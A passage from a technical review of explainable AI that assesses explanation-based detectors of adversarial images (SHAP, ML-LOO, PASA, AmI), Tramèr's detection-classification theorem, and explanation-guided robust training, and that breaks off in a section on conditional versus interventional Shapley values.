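where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ blanked. Yang and colleagues noticed that these scores were more spread out for altered images than for clean ones. They measure the spread by the interquartile range, which is the gap between the score a quarter of the way up the ranked list and the score three quarters of the way up. Their conjecture is that attacks push images into regions where the model's decision is unstable.

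This signal weakens when the network assigns the wrong class with high confidence, so ML-LOO also computes leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remain. It then combines all the spreads in a logistic regression. Like the SHAP detector, it learns from examples of attacks.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, wanted a detector that needed no such examples. Theirs adds random noise $\eta$ to an input and measures how much the network's outputs and the attribution change:

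$$\delta_1=\|Z(x+\eta)-Z(x)\|_1,\qquad \delta_2=\|\mathrm{IG}(x+\eta)-\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1 .$$

$Z$ is the list of the network's raw class scores, $\mathrm{IG}$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute values. Bhusal and colleagues used 5,000 clean images to set a threshold for each quantity, so that PASA would reject a chosen share of clean inputs, such as 1%. PASA rejects an input that falls on the wrong side of either threshold.

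Noise changed the model's outputs more for altered images than for clean ones on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but less on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean colour photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, while altered ones lie far from anything in the training data, where a little more noise makes no difference. They may be right, but the reversal means that what counts as an "abnormal" attribution varies, and someone has to work it out for each collection of images. Bhusal and colleagues also chose the amount of noise by testing which of several detected attacks best, so PASA needs some altered images after all.

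It isn't obvious how much the attributions contribute to PASA. Suppose a network has a single layer, so that $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$ for some weights $w$ and smooth function $H$. With baseline $b$, Integrated Gradients then gives feature $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\bigl[f(x)-f(b)\bigr]\,\frac{w_i\,(x_i-b_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-b_j)} .$$

The bracketed term is the total credit, which completeness fixes, and the fraction is the feature's share of it. When noise changes the output, the attribution scores must change too, so they partly repeat information already in the output. Results were mixed for deep networks, which are more complicated. On CIFAR-10, the outputs alone detected attacks better than the attributions alone for a VGG network, an older and simpler design. For a ResNet, which has extra connections that skip layers, the attributions alone did almost as well as both measures together.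 On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using both measures clearly worked better than using either one alone.

### How many altered images they catch

The SHAP detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector did about as well on attacks that Fidel and colleagues had left out of its training, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.973. This suggests that it had learned something common to many attacks.

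ML-LOO's performance depended more on which attack it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained one version on C&W, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and tested it on others. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was above 0.98 for three of them but only 0.80 for FGSM, a fast attack that alters the image in a single step. A version trained on FGSM itself scored 0.997. Fidel and colleagues trained their detector on many attacks, which may be why it was better at detecting new ones.

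The AUC also averages over every threshold, including many that reject too many clean inputs to be practical. A stricter test is to allow false alarms on 1% of clean images and count how many altered ones the detector catches. Here are both measures for ML-LOO against C&W. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and DenseNet is another network design.

| Images and network | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
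|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% |

From the top row to the bottom, the AUC falls by less than 0.04, but the share of attacks caught falls from 86% to 7%. The SHAP detector, with its AUC of 0.97, could therefore catch most attacks or very few.

PASA's results at 1% false alarms vary even more. The PGD and BIM attacks alter the image in many small steps. The limit on the change was 8/255 for every attack in this table except C&W, where it was 0.15.

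| Images and network | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% | 100% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 18.8% | 53.7% | 34.8% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.6% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 34.5% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 11.2% | 98.8% | 27.1% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 3.9% | 99.1% | 14.7% | 75.2% |

PASA, a detector that uses explanations, caught 82.2% of C&W attacks on a ResNet but 6.8% on a VGG network that classified the same kind of photographs. On MNIST, it caught 2.1% of C&W attacks, while MagNet, an older detector that uses no explanations, caught 86.3%. PASA also caught every PGD attack on MNIST but almost no BIM attacks, even though the two methods are similar.

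Bhusal and colleagues attribute the weak results on MNIST to its small images, which provide few pixels for attribution. They also suggest that PASA works better on deeper networks because these are more sensitive to noise. The table only partly supports this idea, because PASA did much worse at detecting PGD and BIM attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet than on the VGG network.

The size of the alteration also matters. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA caught 12.8% of PGD attacks at a limit of 8/255 and 100% at 64/255. When the attack instead limited straight-line distance, which made the total change far smaller, the AUC was 0.59. PASA is therefore weakest against the subtlest changes, which people are also least likely to notice. On network traffic records, it had AUCs of 0.97 or more on five attacks, although Bhusal and colleagues warn that the altered records may not match traffic anyone could send.

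### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even at its better detection rates, a detector like PASA would mostly raise false alarms, because most inputs are clean. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are altered, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $s$ of the clean ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)s}.$$

If one input in 1,000 is altered, a million images include 1,000 altered ones. With an 82.2% detection rate and 1% false alarms, PASA would flag 822 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 clean images. About 8% of its alarms (822 of 10,812) would therefore be real. With the 6.8% detection rate from the VGG network, that share would be 0.7%.

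An 8% chance is still 76 times the chance for a randomly chosen input, so the alarm is useful if a false one does little harm. An app that checks identity documents can ask for another photograph, but a car reading a stop sign has no time to check with anyone. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, but the lowest rate in either study's tables is 1%. Bhusal and colleagues set that 1% rate on one collection of clean images, and they note that the rate on new ones will probably differ.

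### The AmI detector and its false alarms

False alarms were also central to a dispute about AmI, a detector for face recognition that Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They started from much the same hypothesis as Fidel and colleagues. They argued that a network recognises a clean photograph by features that people can name, such as the eyes and nose, whereas an altered photograph fools it through neurons that don't correspond to any such feature.

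To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed a lot. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons hardly changed. They kept the neurons on both lists and repeated the process for the mouth and each eye. This left fewer than 20 neurons per feature in any layer. They copied the network, then strengthened these neurons and weakened others in the copy. AmI flags a photograph if the copy and the original identify the person in it differently.

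Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack. It caught 94% of altered photographs on average and flagged 9.91% of clean ones. At those rates, if one photograph in 1,000 were altered, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Less selective versions that used only one of the two lists caught about as many attacks but flagged 20% and 31% of clean photographs. So the careful search for nameable features mainly served to reduce false alarms, and other ways of disturbing the network might have caught the attacks just as well. A copy with randomly chosen neurons would have been a useful comparison.

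In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reported that AmI was not robust and detected 0% of untargeted attacks.

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with the original code and data. They found that its performance depended heavily on one setting, $\beta$, which controls how much the copy strengthens the chosen neurons. If such a neuron has the value $v$, its new value is

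$$v'=\Bigl[1.15+1-e^{-(v-m)/(\beta\sigma)}\Bigr]\,v,$$

where $m$ is the minimum and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of these neurons' values. Tao and colleagues gave $\beta$ as 60. At that setting, the copy multiplies a neuron two standard deviations above the minimum by 1.18. At $\beta=5$, it multiplies the same neuron by 1.48. A lower $\beta$ therefore makes the copy less like the original network, whatever photograph it receives.

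With $\beta$ at 60, Ma and Ye got much lower detection rates than Tao and colleagues had published. They could reproduce the published figures only by choosing a different $\beta$ for almost every attack. The patch attacks in this table paste a small image onto the photograph, and the glasses attacks add specially patterned spectacles. Each had two versions with different target identities.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate at $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that gives the published rate |
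|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

The operator of a face recognition system doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't choose $\beta$ to suit it. It is also unclear whether the published false-alarm rate of 9.91% would hold at any of these lower values.

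Ma and Ye then examined Carlini's result using 6,705 photographs altered with C&W. At $\beta=5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 photographs that had fooled the network, including three that it had missed at $\beta=60$. Ma and Ye take this as evidence that the right setting restores detection, but their direct check against Carlini's result depends on those three photographs.

The paper's table of results suggests a different reading. AmI also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the other 5,385 photographs, which the network still identified correctly. At $\beta=60$, it had flagged only 10 of the 4,251 such photographs in that run. An alarm that goes off for every successful attack and 92% of the unsuccessful ones is almost no help in telling whether the network has made a mistake.

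AmI tests whether a prediction rests on recognisable features of a face. If it rejects nine in ten correct predictions on photographs that look normal, the likeliest explanation is that the copy has become too distorted to recognise people. These were not ordinary photographs, though, so 92% isn't AmI's false-alarm rate in normal use, and catching a failed attack may still be useful. Ma and Ye also found that results changed with the operating system and the software library, although they checked only a handful of photographs in each set-up.

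### An attacker who knows about the detector

The high detection rates so far were measured on attacks designed without regard to the detector. In practice, an attacker may know about the detector and design the attack to evade it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks on their SHAP detector to future work.

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA against adaptive attacks, the strongest of which fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet every time and cut PASA's AUC from 0.98 to 0.69. They call this result competitive because four other detectors scored between 0.35 and 0.59 on the same images. They also point out that the attack took about 28 seconds per image, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an ordinary one. That delay matters to someone who wants to alter a million images, but not to someone who needs to get one image past a border check. The 0.69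 probably also overstates PASA's robustness, because the detector's designers also designed the attack, and a determined outsider might design a stronger one.

Attributions can't serve as an independent witness because an attacker can disturb them too. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, review evidence that tiny changes to an input can drastically change gradient-based attributions, including changes that have nothing to do with the model's decision. The cause is curvature. For a small change $\delta$,

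$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H_x\,\delta,$$

where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $x$. Where the function bends sharply, the entries of $H_x$ are large, and the gradient can swing a long way while the output hardly moves. For a detector this means that harmless differences between images can cause false alarms. It also means that an attacker may be able to make the attribution of an altered image look more normal.

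Attribution methods differ in how well they resist attacks on the explanations themselves. Bhusal and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients resists them better than plain gradients do. Even when they attacked the attributions directly, the maps of the altered images overlapped those of the originals by only 43%, but the detector's AUC still fell to 0.75.

Researchers have tried to make attributions steadier by penalising curvature during training, which can take about four times as long as normal training. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead trained with a larger learning rate, so that each step changes the parameters more. Large steps make it hard for training to settle in a narrow valley of the error function, so it tends to end in a flatter region. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model is then also less curved as a function of its input. In their experiments, gradient-based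 attributions became steadier with almost no extra computation.

The gains often didn't carry over to attributions based on attention, which are common for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention gives each part of the input a weight, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to one. A larger learning rate can concentrate nearly all the weight on a few parts, and a small disturbance may then move it to others. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with a function without this constraint, the gains returned.

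Steadier attributions should cause fewer false alarms and be harder to manipulate. But they may also make altered inputs harder to spot, because ML-LOO and PASA rely on differences in how scattered or unstable the attributions are. Only people who train the model can use the method, so it can't help someone who has to explain or protect an existing model.

### Why detection is about as hard as classification

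There is a general reason to doubt that a better attribution method would make detection work. An attribution is computed from the input and the model, so a network, an attribution method and a threshold together form one function that takes an input and returns either a class or a rejection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a theorem about all such functions, whether or not they use explanations.

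Call a detector robust for an input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. The theorem says that anyone who has such a detector can build from it a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. A detector robust at 8/255, for example, yields a classifier robust at 4/255. The classifier works as follows on an input $\hat{x}$:

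1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector doesn't reject, and output the class of that input. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose that $\hat{x}$ is an altered version of $x$ and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector returns a class for $\hat{x}$, the class is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something, since $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but

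$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and the detector must either reject it or classify it correctly. The detector did not reject $x'$, so the class is correct. The same reasoning shows that a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

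This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long for a deep network. Tramèr argues that the theorem is informative despite this slowness, because we don't know how to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. The amount of training data seems to be what limits robustness, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim to have a detector robust at $\epsilon$ should therefore surprise us about as much as a claim to have a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. This lets us judge claims about detectors against the well-tested records for robust classifiers.

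Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One detector for CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another allowed changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned a 3 into an 8. Most of the studies had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks but concluded that they would work against any attack, and later researchers broke several of the detectors.

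One of the two exceptions, Jha and colleagues' 2019 detector for ImageNet, used attributions. It implied an accuracy of at least 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier. Its claim is therefore believable, but someone who cared about robustness would have done better with the classifier. The other exception, by Roth and colleagues, added noise to the input much as PASA does. According to Bhusal and colleagues, another team later defeated it, so a claim can pass Tramèr's check and still be wrong.

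PASA is too recent for Tramèr's list, but the same arithmetic applies. The implied accuracy is at least 100% minus the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and the network's ordinary errors. Against PGD at 32/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA missed 4.8% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. If it did as well against every attack of that size, it would imply a classifier robust at 16/255 with an accuracy of about 90% minus the network's ordinary error rate. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 44% at the smaller distance of 13/255. Bhusal and colleagues don't claim that PASA is this good, and its performance dropped under their own adaptive attack, as one would expect from the theorem.

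Detection can still be useful despite the theorem. A detector can cover twice the distance that an equally good classifier can, and existing methods with mathematically proven guarantees show about this ratio. For CIFAR-10, one such classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and one such detector guarantees 37% at 8/255. A detector may also stop attackers who don't know about it or don't bother to adapt. The proof also requires that the size of an alteration be measured in a way that behaves like a distance, and the usual measure for patches does not. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an explanation could reliably expose a pasted patch or a pair of patterned glasses. At its published setting, AmI caught between 19% and 44% of these attacks.

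## Can explanations be used to make a model harder to fool?

A detector does not make the model itself harder to fool. A more ambitious idea is to repair the model. Developers would use explanations to find in advance which small changes flip a prediction, then retrain the model until those changes stopped working. Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to finding such changes.

### Counterfactuals and attacks

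Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that Wachter and colleagues' search for a counterfactual, which balances a small change against the desired output, can also produce adversarial examples. Sometimes a search for one and a search for the other give exactly the same answer. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied models that are linear near the input, with a score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. At suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' method and two well-known attacks, C&W and DeepFool, all make the change

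$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

where $s$ is the score needed. Take the bank that subtracts 1.5 times an applicant's debts from their income, so that $w=(1,-1.5)$. The rejected applicant scored 15 and needed 30, so the formula has them earn about £4,600 more and owe about £6,900 less. An applicant who really does this has followed good advice, while one who only enters those figures on the form has attacked the model.

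Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals mainly in that the model must misclassify them, whereas it may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake, one could still search for the smallest change to a "3" that makes the classifier output "9", but the result would be a picture of a 9 and so not an adversarial example. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If a bank explained its decision using an input that was close but not the closest, and that input also changed the applicant's sex, the applicant might wrongly conclude that sex had affected the decision.

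Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning. People understand "a higher salary" but not a list of pixel changes. A perfect classifier is a good argument against formal equivalence, because its decisions would have counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples. Browne and Swift's point about meaning matters more to a developer, though, because a list of pixel changes doesn't suggest what to repair.

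Misclassification matters to the developer too. The search finds changes that flip the output, but someone still has to decide whether the new output is wrong. Freiesleben imagines a postal service checking its digit reader. If changing the line at the lower left of a 6 makes the model read it as a 5, the model is working sensibly, but if a few stray dots around a 0 have the same effect, it has a defect. The size of the change doesn't show whether the new output is wrong. An applicant who earns £44,900 when the bank requires £45,000 has a very close counterfactual, and the model may be sound. Photographs are easier to judge because a change too small to see can't alter the right answer, so any flip it causes must be an error. But an ordinary attack program can find those errors by itself, so the developer doesn't need an explanation.

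### Patterns that people cannot see

An explanation would add something if it showed what kind of pattern an attack exploits. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to doubt that it can. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

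$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,\phi(x)\bigr]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new class depended only on the old one, so all the dogs might be relabelled as cats. Every new label looks wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these photographs correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The visible features pointed to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns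 added by the alterations. When the new labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, though a little of that could come from visible features.

A faithful explanation of a network that relies on non-robust features has to credit patterns that look like noise, so it can't also be tidy. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we can't expect explanations of such models to be both faithful and meaningful to people. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already criticized SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which produce cleaner maps than plain gradients, because they may hide a model's sensitivity to background pixels. An attacker can use those pixels, so a developer looking for weak points needs to see them.

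Not all adversarial examples rely on non-robust features. Some exploit what *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular network and don't draw on any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from really useful ones. Explanations would have a better chance if, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises, many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Even then, a heat map that correctly highlighted the nose wouldn't show which detail of it an attacker could exploit, just as highlighting a fox's ear didn't help people tell what the network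 saw in it.

### Penalising the gradient

Developers can also build an explanation into training without anyone having to read it. The simplest candidate is the gradient. Let $L$ be the model's error on an input, and suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. For small changes,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

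where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. A model with small gradients should therefore be hard to fool with small changes. The usual defence, adversarial training, reaches the same goal by generating altered inputs during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks to minimise $L+\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$, which penalises large input gradients, an idea that dates from 1992. They used MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers, and letters in many typefaces. The penalised networks resisted attacks built against other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against changes no larger than those it had trained on, and the penalty generally did better against larger ones. But in the most important test, attacks built against the penalised networks themselves, they seemed vulnerable.

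Those attacks did have to make the image look somewhat more like the digit the attacker was targeting. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants thought 16.4% of the altered digits that fooled a penalised network looked most like the attacker's target, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network.

Later attempts to use gradient penalties on large collections of photographs did poorly until *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) applied one to a modern vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The paper tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, most of which use the model's parameters. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range, the network trained with the penalty classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for normal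 training. Training with the penalty took about 63% as much computation as adversarial training.

They traced the earlier failures to the function that each neuron applies to its input. The common choice, ReLU, has a sharp corner where the gradient jumps. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs gained almost no robustness from the penalty, but the same network with a smooth function did about as well as under adversarial training. This is strong evidence that the penalty works, but weaker support for explanations, because the penalty uses the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and nobody looks at it.

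### Training guided by LIME and Grad-CAM

Two methods from 2026 rely more heavily on explanations. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, call a feature spurious if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME score varies a lot under small disturbances. They blank out the set $S$ of spurious features, retrain the network, and repeat. The quantity to minimise is

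$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\left\|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right\|^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary error, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error on images altered with FGSM, and the last term penalises gradients only at spurious features.

Wang and colleagues' LIME-based method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD attacks with $\epsilon=0.01$ (about 2.6/255) from 44.1% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.1% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100. But the method includes adversarial training, and the baseline network had no defence. Without a comparison with adversarial training alone, we can't tell whether LIME contributed anything. Wang and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed against their method.

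The reference network is also a problem. They chose a well-trained ResNet-50 because its explanations looked sensible, but a normally trained ResNet-50 scored 0% under AutoAttack in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' tests, so the features it relies on are a poor guide to robustness. The results on corrupted photographs are also hard to understand. Under the same PGD attack, the refined network averaged 84.8% on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, but scored 71.4% on the clean photographs. Corrupted photographs should be harder, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups.

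Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with Grad-CAM maps. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the map of image $x$ and $x^{\text{adv}}$ for the image after a PGD attack, they minimise

$$L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{\text{adv}})\bigr)+0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x^{\text{adv}})\|_2\Bigr]+\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(\Phi(x),M(x)\bigr)+L_{\text{reg}} .$$

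$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary error. The bracketed part penalises changes that an attack causes in the output and the map. The BCE term, which I'll call alignment, penalises any mismatch between the map and a guide, $M(x)$, to the parts of the image the model should use. $L_{\text{reg}}$ trains the network on blends of images from the same class.

Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide. This saves paying people to mark the objects, but it is an odd choice because it directs the network more to a white wall than to the black dog in front of it.

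Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Under a ten-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=0.02$, the full method correctly classified 55.7% of the photographs in one collection, LabelMe, while the best of seven competing methods reached 7.3%. The competing methods did not include plain PGD training. A more informative test compared the full method with versions that had parts removed. The table gives accuracy under attack.

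| Photographs | Normal training | Without adversarial training | Without alignment to the guide | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 11.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 7.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 17.2% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Location 38 | 9.8% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 18.9% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
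| Location 100 | 12.1% | 26.6% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

On the remaining collection, Caltech101, accuracy was 97.3% without alignment and 98.2% with it. Adversarial training therefore accounts for most of the gain, and aligning the maps with the guide lowered robustness more often than it raised it. The version without alignment still penalised changes in the maps under attack, so the table doesn't show whether that penalty helps. Chen and colleagues tried four kinds of attack, but they didn't try AutoAttack or an attack designed to defeat their method.

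Alignment changed the explanations but did not clearly improve them. At Location 46, removing the highlighted region lowered the probability of the right class by 58 points with alignment and 38 without, so the highlighted regions mattered more with alignment. But keeping only the highlighted region also lowered the probability more, by 52 points instead of 33.

### Do readable gradients bring robustness?

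Making a model harder to fool can also make its explanations easier for people to read. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that what robust models learn tends to match human perception better. An ordinary network's gradient map looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's map tends to show the outlines of the object. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, so the effect isn't limited to adversarial training.

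A linear model shows why the two might go together. If $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and the sign of $f$ decides the class, the smallest change that flips the output has length

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image $x$ and the gradient $w$. For a given image, the model is more robust exactly when its gradient looks more like the image or its negative. Neither property causes the other, because they are the same quantity. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that in neural networks the connection is stronger the closer the network is to linear.

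Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have readable gradients without showing them any altered images. Their loss was

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{c}\Bigl[1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary error and $g(x,c)$ is the direction in which the image ought to change to look more like class $c$. In the simplest versions, $g$ pointed from the image to another training image of that class, or to the class average. In a more principled version, it came from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The loss depends only on the direction of the gradients, so it doesn't simply make them smaller.

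The resulting networks were much more robust than normally trained ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones, which they outperformed when data were scarce. Adding the same term to two existing forms of adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% in one and 5.25% in the other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues likewise made a network more robust on ImageNet by training it to concentrate its gradients on the edges in an image.

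So readable gradients can make a network more robust, at least when training forces the network to have them. Grad-CAM may have failed to improve robustness for Chen and colleagues because it marks broad regions, and a network can have a sensible map at that scale while still responding to faint patterns in individual pixels. Switching to an explanation method that draws neater pictures doesn't improve robustness, since the model stays the same.

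Only people who can retrain the model can make it harder to fool in this way, and doing so usually makes it less accurate. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 84.2% with normal training to 77.8% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) identifies a regime of excessive robustness. The loss of accuracy matters because the main argument for post-hoc explanation was that a bank could explain its network without giving up any accuracy.

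## Does a high importance score mean that the feature caused the prediction?

A gradient measures how much a model's output responds to a small change in an input, and people tend to read every importance score that way. A rejected loan applicant who sees a high score next to "postcode" will probably assume that a different postcode would have changed the model's output. This is a claim about what causes the model's output, not about whether postcodes affect repayment, and importance scores often don't support it.

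### Observing and intervening

Suppose again that a lending model uses only income, and that applicants in rich postcodes nearly all have high incomes. If you observe that an applicant lives in a rich postcode, you should expect the model to approve them. But if you intervene by changing the postcode on their form, the output stays the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference, in which $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ is the average of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=x)]$ is the average of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$.

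Shapley values depend on this difference, because calculating them requires values for the missing features. Let $x_S$ be the known features of the case and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing ones. There are two common ways to define the expected output:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional version fills in the missing features with values from cases that share the known features. The interventional version fills them in with values from all cases, which breaks any link between the known and missing features.

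Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show what this does with a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In their data the two features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the input $(1,1)$, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
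| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

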